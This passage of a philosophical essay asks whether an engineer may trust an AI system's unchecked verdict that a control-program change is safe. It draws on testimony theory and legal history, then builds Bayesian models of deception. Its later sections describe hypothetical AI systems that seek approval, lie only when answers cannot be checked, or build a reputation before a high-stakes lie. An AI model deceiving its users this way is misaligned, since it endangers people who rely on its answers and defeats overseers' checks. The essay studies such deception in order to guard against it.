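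This reply makes responsibility important as a cause of reliability, but it doesn't show that a guarantee is a separate kind of reason for belief. If people's statements are reliable partly because people bear responsibility for them, and the AI system bears none, then something else must make its answers reliable, and the engineer can look for it.

Another objection reported in the encyclopedia suggests that assurance can't be the only source of justification. To recognise a telling in Hinchman's sense, a hearer must have a belief about what the speaker intends her to believe about the speaker's intentions. Children usually can't form such beliefs until they are five or six, and some autistic people become able to much later or not at all. Yet they learn from what their parents tell them. If they can be justified in believing a speaker without grasping any guarantee, the engineer might be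 justified in believing a system that gives none.

### Trusting a speaker who wants to be believed

Liars also give guarantees, and Faulkner builds his theory on this difficulty, which he calls the problem of cooperation and summarises in *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (Faulkner, Longworth and colleagues, 2012). Hearers want information, but speakers want to influence their hearers. A speaker who wants to be believed doesn't necessarily want to tell the truth, because a successful lie influences the hearer just as well. Faulkner concludes that a hearer needs a reason to take any particular statement as an expression of knowledge, and he thinks trust can provide one.

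He distinguishes two kinds of trust. If a colleague always gets to work early, you might leave your keys at home, trusting that she will be there to let you in. This is predictive trust, and if she is late one day, she hasn't betrayed you. With affective trust, you depend on someone to do something and expect them to do it because you are depending on them. A hearer who trusts a speaker in this way feels let down if she discovers that he was guessing, even if he guessed right.

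Affective trust includes an optimistic view of the speaker's motives and abilities. The hearer expects him to treat her need for the truth as a reason to tell it, and presumes he will. This presumption is not a belief, and it can survive some evidence against it. If a friend accused by the police asks you to believe he is innocent, you can trust him even though the evidence looks bad. Faulkner holds that the hearer's belief is justified when the speaker knows the truth and tells it because she needs it. When he is lying or doesn't know, her belief is reasonable but unjustified, like that of someone having a realistic hallucination.

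Guy Longworth, writing in the same symposium, asks how an act of faith could lead to knowledge. He interprets Faulkner as saying that trust gives the hearer access to a reason that comes from elsewhere. Longworth also discusses Kant's example of a doctor who can't identify the illness endangering his patient and settles on consumption because he can think of nothing better. The doctor has a practical reason to act on this diagnosis, but he doesn't know whether it is right. The engineer could be in a similar position if her manager wanted the program running by Monday. The deadline would be a reason to act on the system's answer, but it wouldn't make the answer more likely to be true.

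Affective trust can succeed only if the engineer's dependence can motivate the system. Álvarez and Espinosa argue in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (2024) that such trust makes sense only among people who live under shared social norms, so we can rely on machines but not trust them. But training might produce a system that takes more care when a user badly needs a correct answer, whether or not it belongs to a society.

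But the engineer's dependence could also make the system less truthful. If training has led it to seek her approval, signs that she is worried may make it more likely to reassure her. Faulkner's optimism is sensible among people because we know that most of them will help a stranger who needs directions. The engineer doesn't know how her need will affect the system, and if she presumes that it will make the system truthful, she assumes an answer to the question that worries her.

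### Norms that make truth-telling the rule

Graham doubts that reason alone makes speakers truthful, so he uses social norms to explain why it is usually reasonable to be optimistic about people. People grow up among others who expect the truth and disapprove of lying, and most come to share that attitude. They then tell the truth partly because they think they should, even when nobody would discover a lie. If most speakers follow the norm, hearers can be entitled to believe them without investigating each one.

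Tanesini's *The gift of testimony* treats telling as offering a gift. On this account, the hearer responds with gratitude, which gratifies the speaker, and reciprocal norms of trust and trustfulness solve the problem of cooperation. This seems to describe giving someone directions well, but a salesman's patter less well. The engineer's gratitude would be good evidence of accuracy only if people were never grateful for inaccurate answers.

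Mona Simion argues that a social contract gives us a default right to believe what we are told. The contract makes it the default for speakers to follow the norms of assertion, she says, and so for hearers to believe them. People can still lie, just as drivers can still cross into oncoming traffic. But we assume that approaching cars will keep to their own side, and we could hardly drive if we didn't.

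An AI system has not agreed to a contract, but few people remember agreeing to one either, so the 'contract' matters less than whether the system follows the norm of honesty. Its developer belongs to a society that expects honesty and can train the system to meet that expectation, somewhat as parents raise a child. Parents punish only the lies they catch, so a child might learn not to lie or might learn not to get caught. Our experience with people gives us some idea how often children learn not to lie, but the engineer has no similar experience with AI systems. Social norms make it reasonable for her to trust strangers, but they give her little reason to trust the system until she has evidence that it follows them when nobody can check.

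### Asking something of both sides

Lackey's hybrid view places requirements on both speaker and hearer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks a hearer needs reasons of her own for believing a speaker, but they need only be strong enough to make believing not irrational. The speaker must also actually be reliable. This explains why Sam, who has no reasons, shouldn't believe the alien's diary, and why a traveller with fairly weak reasons can believe a stranger's directions. Lackey doesn't require the speaker to guarantee what she says, or even to believe it, so the creationist teacher can pass on the theory of evolution.

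Suppose that engineers at two plants ask two AI systems whether similar changes are safe, and both systems say yes. Each system has correctly answered a thousand questions that the engineers could check, but only the first is just as accurate when nobody can check its answers. If the thousand correct answers are enough that believing the system is not irrational, then on Lackey's view the engineer who asked the first system is justified and the one who asked the second is not, though neither can tell which kind of system she has.

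That is a reasonable verdict on the two beliefs, because the quality of a source should affect what people can learn from it. But it doesn't help either engineer decide whether to run the program. The thousand answers also may not be enough to meet what the account requires of the hearer, since they are weak evidence about answers that nobody can check.

### Who answers for a machine

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machine output can justify belief only when people accept responsibility for it. They draw on Robert Brandom, who thinks that to assert something is to commit yourself to defending it and acting on it. He imagines a two-year-old who announces "The house is on fire" but wouldn't think of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child doesn't grasp what the words commit a speaker to, and so can't really mean them. If assertion requires such commitments,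 and nobody can hold a machine responsible for anything, then machines don't make assertions.

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it. They argue that people seldom notice this because a designer, manufacturer or regulator has usually vouched for a machine before anyone uses it. When an engineer believes a pressure gauge, she is really relying on those people.

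One objection is that reliable output can inform us even if nobody takes responsibility for it. In another of Brandom's examples, a parrot has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot is committed to nothing, but a listener can still infer that something red is nearby. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a boy with chronic pain whom 17 doctors had failed to diagnose correctly. His mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT, which identified his condition. If ChatGPT is reliable enough about such cases, its answer was a reason to investigate that condition even if nobody had vouched for the answer.

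Sparrow and Flenady accept that a listener can make the inference about the parrot, but say the listener is responsible for making it. They also allow that someone may vouch for a machine without fully understanding how it works. It may be enough that a person with a record of sound judgment has watched it perform reliably over time. Given these concessions, it is too strong to say that output is worthless if nobody vouches for it. The concessions leave a more modest claim, that someone must answer for treating the output as a reason, which is sensible advice about how people should use machines.

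At the plant, that person will probably be the engineer. Sparrow and Flenady warn that we may end up blaming people for claims they had no way to back up. Everyone who relies on the engineer is also at risk. If she signs a form saying that the change is safe, the plant manager may believe it because a competent engineer has vouched for it. But if her only ground is the system's answer, her signature adds nothing to the evidence and makes it harder for the manager to see how little evidence there is.

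Löhr thinks the developer can't answer instead for each thing a chatbot says. If I tell you that the bank is open on Sundays, I owe you in particular the truth, and you have a special right to complain if I was wrong. Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a household assistant that keeps learning from its owner, saying that the sun is shining when it isn't. Amazon would have to answer for a defective product if such mistakes went on for months, but Löhr thinks it would be wrong to blame Amazon for that one remark. Nobody else seems to be responsible for it either. Löhr calls this a speech-act responsibility gap, and would rather broaden our notion of responsibility to cover chatbots than deny that they speak.

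The example helps Löhr's case because the remark is trivial and the manual tells buyers to expect mistakes while Alexa learns. A company that sold a system for checking valve programs would have a weaker excuse. It could promise, for instance, that no more than one in a thousand of the changes the system marks as safe will prove dangerous. But that promise would cover the product as a whole, and the engineer wants to know about one change. The system could be wrong about that change without the company breaking its promise.

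Broadening our notion of responsibility wouldn't solve her problem. We might say that the system owes her the truth, and even demand an apology when it is wrong, but its answers wouldn't become more accurate unless this also changed how the system or its developer behaved.

### Liability and retraining in place of blame

Blame can change a speaker's behaviour, and the prospect of it can make a speaker careful beforehand. Suppose the law required the developer to pay for the damage whenever the system called a dangerous change safe and a valve jammed. The developer would have a reason to find and correct such errors, whether or not the system cared about anything. The engineer could also claim compensation from the developer, which is part of what a consultant's guarantee would have given her.

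But the threat of liability can improve the system's answers only if the developer acts on it, and the developer can correct only the errors it can find. It might also overcorrect. If it has to pay for a false "safe" but not for a false "unsafe", it can avoid all liability by making the system label every change unsafe. A milder bias towards caution might help the engineer by giving her more reason to believe a "safe" answer. Before relying on this, though, she would need to know that the law had changed the system's answers and not just the warnings that came with it.

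Retraining acts on the system directly, so it can change the system's answers even if, as Butlin and Viebahn think, nothing can be bad for a language model. Hinchman, writing about human speakers in the symposium on Faulkner, says that an untrustworthy speaker can become trustworthy if her dispositions to be accurate and sincere are reformed. But he adds that finding out whether this has happened is harder than inspecting some gears.

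It is also hard to tell how correction has changed an AI system. If a developer retrains a system on the false answers that people have caught, the system may become more accurate in general, or only on the kinds of question where people catch mistakes. It could pass the same tests either way.

Retraining also happens only after someone notices a mistake, whereas a conscientious person can act on mistakes that nobody else has noticed. A consultant who realises during the night that he forgot one of the valves will ring the engineer in the morning. A developer could similarly warn everyone who had used a faulty version of its system, as a car maker recalls cars with bad brakes. But the warning would help the engineer only if someone discovered the fault before she ran the program.

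## What a motive to deceive does to the right to believe

Liability gives a developer a reason to make its system accurate, but many speakers have a reason to mislead. McBrayer adapts *caveat emptor*, the warning to buyers, into a rule for hearers, *caveat auditor* ("let the hearer beware"). The rule covers politics, product reviews and fake news, and under it hearers should consider their own incentives as well as the speaker's. A buyer who already wants a car has a motive to believe the salesman, and the engineer has a motive to believe that her change is safe.

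### Incentives to speak and incentives to be believed

An incentive, in this sense, makes someone with a stake more likely to act in a certain way. It doesn't guarantee the action, so a salesman on commission may still tell the truth about the brakes. But when a speaker's incentives conflict with the hearer's aim of learning the truth, the conflict is a defeater for what the speaker says. Brecka points out that this is a rule for revising trust after learning about a speaker's incentives. It leaves open how much trust to start with, which is what the engineer most needs to know.

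According to Brecka, McBrayer also distinguishes presentation incentives, which are incentives to say something whether or not the hearer accepts it, from doxastic incentives, which are incentives to make the hearer believe it. Suppose a shop orders an assistant to recommend an extended warranty to every customer. A customer learns nothing about the warranty from his recommendation, but if she asks what the warranty excludes, he has no reason to hide the answer. Another assistant earns a commission on each warranty he sells, so he has a reason to shape everything he says to her.

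Brecka sets this distinction aside, but it affects how the engineer should test the AI system. If training rewarded the system only for sounding approving, it would probably call most changes safe, and she could expose the habit by submitting a few that she knows are faulty. If training rewarded it for being believed, the same test would make it look honest, because it would do better to condemn the obviously faulty changes so that its approval of the others was more convincing.

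The danger McBrayer sees in an opposed expert comes partly from selective lying. A salesman who can't tell good brakes from bad can only praise every car, but one who can tell the difference can lie only about the cars with bad brakes.

Interests can also distort what a speaker sincerely believes. Müller (2022) draws on research showing that people form beliefs partly because those beliefs are useful.

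### Four men on a car lot

Does a hearer lose her right to believe a speaker only if she thinks the speaker has a conflict of interest, or is it enough that the conflict exists or that she could have known about it? McBrayer holds that thinking there is a conflict is enough, and Brecka reads him as holding that it is also necessary. On McBrayer's view, a conspiracy theorist who thinks the government has a conflict of interest does have a reason to distrust what it says, and her mistake is thinking that the conflict exists.

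Brecka tentatively proposes another test, under which a hearer must lower her trust because of a conflict of interest if and only if she is in a position to know about the conflict. Since nobody can know a falsehood, an imaginary conflict never requires distrust under this test. Brecka compares four cases in which a man tells a buyer that a car has good brakes.

| Is he a salesman? | Evidence that he is | What the buyer thinks | If belief is what matters | If being in a position to know is what matters |
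|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Strong but misleading | He is | Lower trust | No need to, but doing so is excusable |
| No | None | He is | Lower trust | No need to, and doing so is inexcusable |
| Yes | Strong | He isn't | No need to | Lower trust |
| Yes | None | He isn't | No need to | Lower trust, but failing to is excusable |

Whether a hearer has the right to believe a speaker seems not to depend on whether the hearer thinks the speaker has a motive to deceive. A buyer who assumes without evidence that every man on the lot is a salesman shouldn't lose his right to believe what they say because of that prejudice, and a buyer who ignores a salesman's uniform shouldn't keep his right by ignoring it.

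Brecka's test works less well when good evidence is misleading. If a man wears the lot's hat and shirt and calls himself "something of a salesman", a sensible buyer becomes wary. Brecka thinks the buyer has failed to comply with a norm but has an excuse, and adds that the same evidence may require her to doubt the man for other reasons, such as that he may be a liar. But a buyer who responds sensibly to good evidence doesn't seem to need an excuse.

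A salesman who shows no sign of being one is a harder case. Brecka first says that the buyer is in a position to know about the salesman's conflict of interest, but then says in a note that she may not be. The note is more plausible, because nothing she has seen or remembers would reveal the conflict. If the note is right, an undetectable conflict doesn't by itself make her belief unreasonable, though it may stop her from gaining knowledge.

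The right to believe, then, seems to depend on the evidence the hearer has or ought to have gathered. But all four buyers have made up their minds about the man, whereas the engineer hasn't made up hers about the AI system and has no evidence that would settle the matter.

### The costs of suspicion

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in 1979 that it is an insult, and may be an injury, not to be believed. Dormandy (2020) explains how the injury happens in *Exploitative Epistemic Trust*. A speaker also trusts her hearer to give her the credibility she deserves. If he doesn't, she may lose confidence in what she knows or stop sharing it.

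Telling a speaker "You only say that because they pay you" is a particularly hurtful way to disbelieve them, because it replaces their reasons with a motive. A. K. Flowerree calls this psychologizing and thinks it permissible when the hearer is in a position to know that the speaker is in bad faith. Brecka adopts the same limit for attributing conflicts of interest. The limit makes sense for accusations, but a hearer who withholds belief because she knows nothing about a speaker's motives hasn't accused anyone. And if nothing can be bad for a language model, as Butlin and Viebahn suspect, the engineer can doubt the system without wronging it.

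Suspicion has drawbacks for the hearer too. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, discusses an anonymous Twitter account that seemed to belong to an anthropology professor. In July 2020 a neuroscientist announced that the professor had died of Covid-19, and it soon emerged that the neuroscientist had invented her. People who had believed in her blamed themselves for missing the signs. She had used stock photographs, for example, and collected donations through the neuroscientist's payment account. But Levy argues that these signs fitted a real professor about equally well, since one without tenure who was hiding from her employer might have done the same.

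Like Fricker, Levy thinks people monitor speakers mostly unconsciously. They can't easily decide to check just a little more, because most evidence about honesty is ambiguous. Someone looking for deceit will read friendliness as manipulation, nervousness as guilt and confidence as an act, and so will reject more honest speakers than dishonest ones. This will do the most harm to people who are already believed less because of prejudice. Levy concludes that people in well-functioning networks should trust by default until deception becomes common enough to outweigh the benefits of trust.

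People may be better at partial distrust than this suggests. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) reports experiments with financial, property and medical decisions. Participants discounted advice when a selfish speaker benefited from manipulating them, discounted it less when the speaker seemed benevolent, and trusted a speaker more when they shared the speaker's incentive. McBrayer recommends much the same approach, but it requires some idea of what the speaker stands to gain.

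Levy's default of trust also depends on feedback. The invented professor's story was exposed quickly because many people could compare what they knew, and Levy expects people to become more vigilant automatically as fraud increases. The engineer gets almost no feedback on answers that nobody can check, so Levy's argument gives her little reason to trust the system by default. The warning about ambiguous evidence still applies to her. If she studies the answer's wording for signs of deceit, a confident "safe" will seem glib and a cautious one evasive. She would do better to decide in advance which test results would change her mind.

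### What an outsider can find out

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- what qualified judges think of each expert, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Interests are often the easiest of these to discover. If one expert has a reason to lie and the other doesn't, a novice with no other evidence should favour the second. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may fund trials of the more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone distorted the results. But a reader who knows that a drug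 company paid for a study has a reason to examine a favourable result more closely.

Harris (2024), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility*, agrees that interests can be easier to understand than evidence. Most people can see why someone with ties to the fossil fuel industry might deny climate change, even if they can't follow the climate data. But conspiracy theories also spread false beliefs about what experts have to gain. Harris is more sceptical about judging experts by how well they argue. Goldman suggests that an expert who can answer every objection probably knows more than one who can't. But in a debate, a flat-Earther can prepare for a few familiar arguments, while the scientist may face any number of bad ones. A system that can produce a fluent answer to any objection has a similar advantage over the engineer.

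A second expert's agreement is also worth less than it seems. Call the experts X and Y and the claim H. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds to the evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If a second source agrees with the first 80 per cent of the time whether the first is right or wrong, its agreement is no evidence that the first is right. Asking a second AI system to check the first carries this risk if the two had similar training.

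Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, even though novices can't judge an expert's answers when the expert gives them. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. The engineer could likewise look for changes that the system called safe and that other plants have since run with for years. Such cases would be better evidence than her own tests, because nobody could check the system's answers when it gave them. That record would still not reveal faults that appear only in rare conditions.

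Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more optimistic than Goldman, arguing that anyone with a high-school education and web access can judge whether scientists are expert, honest and responsible. Anderson ranks expertise in eight levels, from lay people to leaders of the field. The list of signs of dishonesty begins with a conflict of interest, followed by past misconduct, misleading use of data and misrepresenting opponents. Irresponsible scientists avoid peer review or keep repeating a claim after others have refuted it. For example, a listener needs no anatomy to see the problem when someone denies that transitional fossils exist, hears a palaeontologist describe a series of them leading to modern whales, and simply repeats the denial. Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus.

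These criteria work because scientists leave public records and have rivals who would like to expose them, so failing to find a conflict of interest is some evidence that there isn't one. A search for the AI system's interests would find the developer's, but it probably wouldn't reveal what training had led the system to aim at. Failing to find a motive to deceive would therefore be only weak evidence that the system had none.

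### How courts treated interested witnesses

English common law once barred people from testifying if they stood to gain or lose money by the verdict, and it barred the parties to the case as well. Judges feared that such people would commit perjury and that juries would believe them. The rule was crude, since a trivial sum could disqualify a witness, yet a father could testify for his son. In that case the courts left the jury to consider how affection might bias him. Some witnesses regained the right to testify by signing away their claims.

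Jeremy Bentham attacked the rule against testimony from interested witnesses in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). The people with most at stake in a dispute often know most about it, so excluding them deprived courts of valuable evidence. He also argued that the same motive can lead one witness to lie and another to tell the truth. He concluded that courts should hear suspect witnesses and question them closely.

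Parliament lifted the ban on interested witnesses in stages. The Evidence Act 1843 admitted those who were not parties, an Act of 1851 admitted the parties themselves in most civil cases, and the Criminal Evidence Act 1898 allowed defendants in general to testify on oath. The preamble to the 1843 Act explains that those who decide a case should have full information and judge for themselves how far to believe each witness. An interest now counted against a witness's credibility but no longer barred him from testifying. This was reasonable because courts could test what he said. The opposing lawyer could bring out the interest, press him for details and compare his answers with documents, and the witness risked prosecution if he lied.

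Courts reasoned differently about statements against interest. They normally refused hearsay, a report of what someone had said outside court, because nobody could cross-examine the original speaker. But they admitted a dead person's statements against his own financial or property interests, on the theory that people seldom invent facts that cost them money. In *Higham v Ridgway* (1808), the judges accepted a deceased man-midwife's records as evidence of a child's date of birth because the entry also recorded that the family had paid his bill, which would have counted against any later claim for the money. The exception applied only if the speaker knew he was speaking against his interest, since otherwise the prospect of loss could not have made him careful.

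However, recording the date of birth did not go against the midwife's interests. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that the equivalent American exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, because a liar can mix damaging truths with useful falsehoods. Levy notes that speakers outside court also gain credibility when they seem to be testifying against their own interests, and that impostors can exploit this by posing as members of a group whose interests their claims would damage.

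The engineer should be careful if the system admits a small flaw in her change and then calls it safe. The admission makes the verdict more credible only if it worked against the system's aims, and she can't tell whether it did without knowing those aims. The rules on interested witnesses also assume that someone can discover what a witness has to gain. Under the old rule, a lawyer who objected to a witness had to show that the witness had an interest, so a witness whose interests nobody could discover would have been allowed to testify. But he would still have faced cross-examination and the penalties for perjury.

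### Is ignorance of motive a defeater?

Fred Dretske described a visitor to a zoo who sees what looks like a zebra. What she sees doesn't rule out a mule painted to look like one, but she can normally ignore that possibility because zoos don't paint mules. If she had heard that this zoo sometimes did, she would have to look more closely. Many epistemologists conclude that to know something, a person must be able to rule out the relevant alternatives, but not every conceivable one.

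This gives the engineer a reason to treat her ignorance as a defeater. She needs to rule out the alternative that the system would call the change safe even if it weren't. She can't do that from the answer "safe", because such a system would give the same answer. The alternative is relevant because training on people's approval could easily produce such a system.

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would rule out believing most strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is less clear that you may believe a stranger who says your team won than that you may believe a friend who is a reliable sports reporter. But few people would say that you may not believe the stranger, even though you don't know his motives and he might be teasing you or support the other side. Science would suffer as well. Levy mentions a physics paper with more than 5,000 authors,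 none of whom could have checked all the others' work, let alone their motives. If not knowing people's motives always took away the right to believe them, we would know very little.

This objection overlooks the difference between not knowing about a particular case and not knowing what such cases are usually like. When you believe the stranger about the match, you don't know the stranger's motives, but you do know that people seldom lie about a score. The engineer has less of this general knowledge to go on when deciding whether to believe the source.

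Ignorance of motive also matters only when different motives would lead to different answers. A passer-by will point a traveller to the right hotel whether he is kind, bored or in a hurry. Similarly, almost none of the aims that training is likely to have given an AI system would lead it to name the wrong capital for Chad. But if a change to a valve program is dangerous, a system that aims at correct answers will try to say so, while one that aims at approval may call it safe.

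So ignorance of a source's motives is a defeater when the hearer has reason to take seriously a motive that would lead the source to say the same thing even if it were false, and has no idea how common that motive is. Brecka's test would not require the engineer to lower her trust, but it concerns only conflicts of interest she is in a position to know about, and Brecka allows that a hearer may have other grounds for doubt.

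This brings back the demand for positive reasons, which anti-reductionists reject, but only for some sources. A hearer with no reason to take a misleading motive seriously keeps her default right to believe and needn't investigate anyone. The duty to doubt comes from something the hearer knows, as in Perrine's answer to the case of the alien's notebook.

### What separates a stranger from an AI system

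An AI system has no commission to earn and no grudge against anyone, which gives us reason to dismiss the familiar motives for lying. But this doesn't show what the system does aim at, so it isn't enough to establish that the system deserves more trust than a passer-by.

How a source was selected or shaped also matters. Nobody chose the passer-by for his ability to satisfy travellers, but a dealership tends to keep the salesmen who sell cars, whether they do it by being honest or by being persuasive. Training on human ratings is more like the dealership, because it reinforces whatever produces answers that people like. The engineer therefore knows something about the pressures that shaped the system, and that knowledge gives some reason for caution.

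Strangers also differ from one another, so if one passer-by sends travellers the wrong way, the next will probably correct him. Copies of an AI system share the same training. If that training gave one copy an aim to mislead, the others probably have it too, and every engineer who asks may get the same bad advice. The similarity also helps researchers, who learn something about all the copies when they discover what one of them aims at.

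These differences don't depend on the system being a machine. A buyer should hesitate to believe a man in ordinary clothes on a car lot, because many people who talk about brakes there want to sell something. An AI system could come to resemble the passer-by if people learned how often training produces misleading aims and on which questions those aims affect the answers.

Without that knowledge, the engineer has a defeater for "the change is safe" that a traveller doesn't have for "the hotel is three blocks down the road". She shouldn't simply believe the system, but like a juror after 1843, she can hear what it says and decide how much weight to give it.

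## How much an unchecked statement from a possible deceiver is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much weight a statement deserves. It is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that he would make it if it were false. The two car salesmen discussed earlier each described 90 of 100 cars correctly. The careless one said "good" of 90 per cent of the good cars and 10 per cent of the bad ones, so his "good" had a likelihood ratio of 9. The dishonest one said it of all the good cars and half of the bad ones, so his had a ratio of only 2.

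To use the ratio, a hearer multiplies it by the odds she would have given before the speaker said anything. The lot held 80 good cars and 20 bad ones, so the odds that a car was good were 4 to 1. When the dishonest man calls a car good, the odds rise to 8 to 1, so one in nine of the cars he praises has bad brakes, as the earlier count showed.

### Putting a number on "safe"

Suppose the engineer thinks, before she asks, that her change is 70 per cent likely to be safe. If the AI system is honest, it gives the right answer with probability *a*, whether or not the change is safe. But with probability *q* it is a deceiver, which here means that it would answer "safe" to this question whatever the truth. This definition doesn't require intent, so it includes both a system that training has pushed towards approval and one that has found the fault and hides it.

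If the change is safe, she hears "safe" from an honest system that gets it right or from a deceiver. The total probability is (1 − *q*)*a* + *q*. If the change is unsafe, she hears "safe" from an honest system that makes a mistake or, again, from a deceiver. That probability is (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) + *q*. The likelihood ratio of "safe" is therefore

((1 − *q*)*a* + *q*) / ((1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) + *q*).

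With an accuracy of 0.95, the answer is worth this much:

| Probability that the system is a deceiver (*q*) | Likelihood ratio of "safe" | Probability that the change is safe, after hearing "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

If the AI is honest, its answer of "safe" lowers the estimated risk from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. With a one-in-ten chance of deception, the risk after that answer is about 6 per cent. The answer still has some value when deception is as likely as honesty, because it lowers the estimate to 19 per cent. The estimate stays at 30 per cent only if the AI is certain to be deceptive.

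Choosing *q* is the hard part. If she is torn between two values, she can use their average for a single answer, so a system that is equally likely to have a *q* of 0 or 0.2 is worth the same as one with a *q* of 0.1. But she may have no values to average, and dividing the probability equally among the possibilities gives an answer that depends on how she lists them. If she lists honest and deceptive, *q* is 0.5, but if she lists honest, too approving and too cautious, each gets a third. A range better reflects what she knows. If she can say only that *q* lies between 0.05 and 0.5, the probability that her change is safe lies between 0.81 and 0.96, and she may find that only part of this range would justify running the program.

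### Why greater competence has a limited effect

A perfectly competent system has an accuracy of 1, which reduces the formula to 1/*q*, the highest possible likelihood ratio for a given *q*. If *q*, the chance that the system is a deceiver, is one in ten, no improvement in its knowledge of control programs can raise the likelihood ratio of "safe" above 10.

Making an honest system perfectly accurate would raise the ratio from 6.6 to 10. Halving the chance of deception while keeping accuracy at 0.95 would raise it to 9.8. So as systems become more accurate, evidence about their aims becomes more useful to the engineer than further evidence about their skill.

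The ceiling matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. If she wanted to be 99 per cent sure before running the program on the plant, she would need a likelihood ratio of about 42. Even an infallible system could supply that only if the chance of deception were below 2.4 per cent.

Asking another copy of the system doesn't remove the ceiling either. Suppose the copies are either all honest or all deceivers, because they had the same training, and honest copies make mistakes independently. With *q* at 0.1, a second "safe" raises the combined ratio from 6.6 to 8.9. The ratio can never exceed 10, however many copies agree, because deceivers would all agree too.

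### Unwelcome answers

If the system answers "unsafe", the engineer knows it must be honest, because the kind of deceiver she feared would have said "safe". The answer's likelihood ratio in favour of danger is therefore *a*/(1 − *a*), or 19. The ratio is the same whether she began by thinking deception unlikely or almost certain. The probability that her change is safe falls from 0.70 to 0.11. The car buyer reasons the same way when he believes the salesman about the worn clutch.

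But the engineer doesn't know which way a misdirected system would err. A developer that feared lawsuits might have trained it to be too cautious. Suppose a deceiver is equally likely to be one that always says "safe" or one that always says "unsafe", with *q* still at 0.1. Then each answer has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. "Safe" is somewhat more credible than before, because only half of the possible deceivers would say it, while the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" is halved. If she thought a deceiver was four times as likely to be the kind that always says "safe", the ratios would be 7.5 for "safe" and 13.5 for "unsafe".

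### What a track record adds

The system has correctly answered a thousand questions that the engineer could check. Suppose that a deceiver would lie on each checked question with probability *r*, and would otherwise be as accurate as an honest system. A deceiver is then 1 − *r* times as likely as an honest system to answer each question correctly. After *n* correct answers, the odds that the system is a deceiver are (1 − *r*)ⁿ times what they were.

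Suppose the engineer began with a *q* of 0.1. If a deceiver would lie on one checked question in a hundred, a thousand correct answers reduce the chance that she is dealing with one to about one in 200,000. If it would lie on one in a thousand, the chance falls only to about 4 per cent. If it lies only when nobody can check, *r* is zero, and the chance stays at 10 per cent however many correct answers she gets.

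She may not know which kind of deceiver to worry about. If she splits her 10 per cent equally between deceivers that lie on one checked question in a hundred and deceivers that never lie when they might be caught, her record practically rules out the first kind. The chance of deception falls to a little over 5 per cent, and more checking won't lower it further.

The kinds of questions in the record also matter. A system that approves too readily will be right about every safe change, so only its answers about faulty changes can test for that bias. If 900 of her thousand questions were about safe changes, she has 100 useful observations.

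Honest mistakes also make a deceiver harder to detect. Suppose honest systems are wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a deceiver makes the same mistakes but also lies on one checked question in a hundred. A wrong answer is only about 1.2 times as likely from the deceiver, so the engineer learns very little from finding one. Tax inspectors deal with a similar problem by not telling people whose returns they will examine. The engineer could likewise ask her questions first and then choose at random which answers to check. That would work if the system couldn't tell which questions she was able to check, but the size of her valve program may reveal this.

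### Reputations worth spending

So far the deceiver has lied at a fixed rate, but a calculating one would choose when to lie. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an agent whose motives are uncertain. The agent becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, which an agent with bad motives can also do. At some point, that agent gains more by deceiving than by staying credible. A salesman who hopes to sell a family its next five cars has a reason to be honest about this one, but he loses that reason when he is about to retire.

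A record of honest answers makes bad motives less likely, because some badly motivated agents would already have lied. But it also lets an agent gain more from the next lie, because the hearer is more likely to believe it. The danger is greatest when a lie would gain the agent much more than usual, so a thousand good answers about minor changes should reassure the engineer less about a change to the whole plant than about another minor change.

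Experiments confirm that people will give up a gain now to be believed later. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint venture in which a leader had private information about the returns and often profited more than the followers when everyone invested. Leaders protected their credibility by passing up some chances to give advice that might have paid them.

An AI system has reason to build a reputation for honesty only if it gains something from being believed later. A system whose training led it to seek approval for each answer separately has no such reason. It would lie as readily in its first answers as in later ones, so it should be easier to catch.

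### Cheap talk

The formula assumes that a deceiver always says "safe". Economists have also studied speakers whose interests partly agree with the hearer's, and who know that the hearer will allow for their bias. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such speakers can still convey information, though only imprecisely, through cheap talk, which consists of statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and the hearer cannot verify.

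Suppose the engineer can run the new program on any share of the plant's valves, from none (0) to all (1). The right share depends on how good the change is. Only the system knows the right share, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She wants to choose the right share, while the system wants her to choose a share 0.1 higher. Each loses the square of the difference between the share she chooses and the share they want.

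The system can't credibly report exact figures. If she took them literally, it would say 0.6 when the right share was 0.5. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would have a reason to add 0.2. But it can credibly say whether the right share is "low" or "high", provided the cutoff between them is 0.3. She then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high".

To see why the boundary falls at 0.3, call it *c*. Her two choices are then *c*/2 and (1 + *c*)/2. When the right share is exactly *c*, the system wants *c* + 0.1, and it must be indifferent between her two choices, so that figure has to lie halfway between them:

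*c* + 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 0.3.

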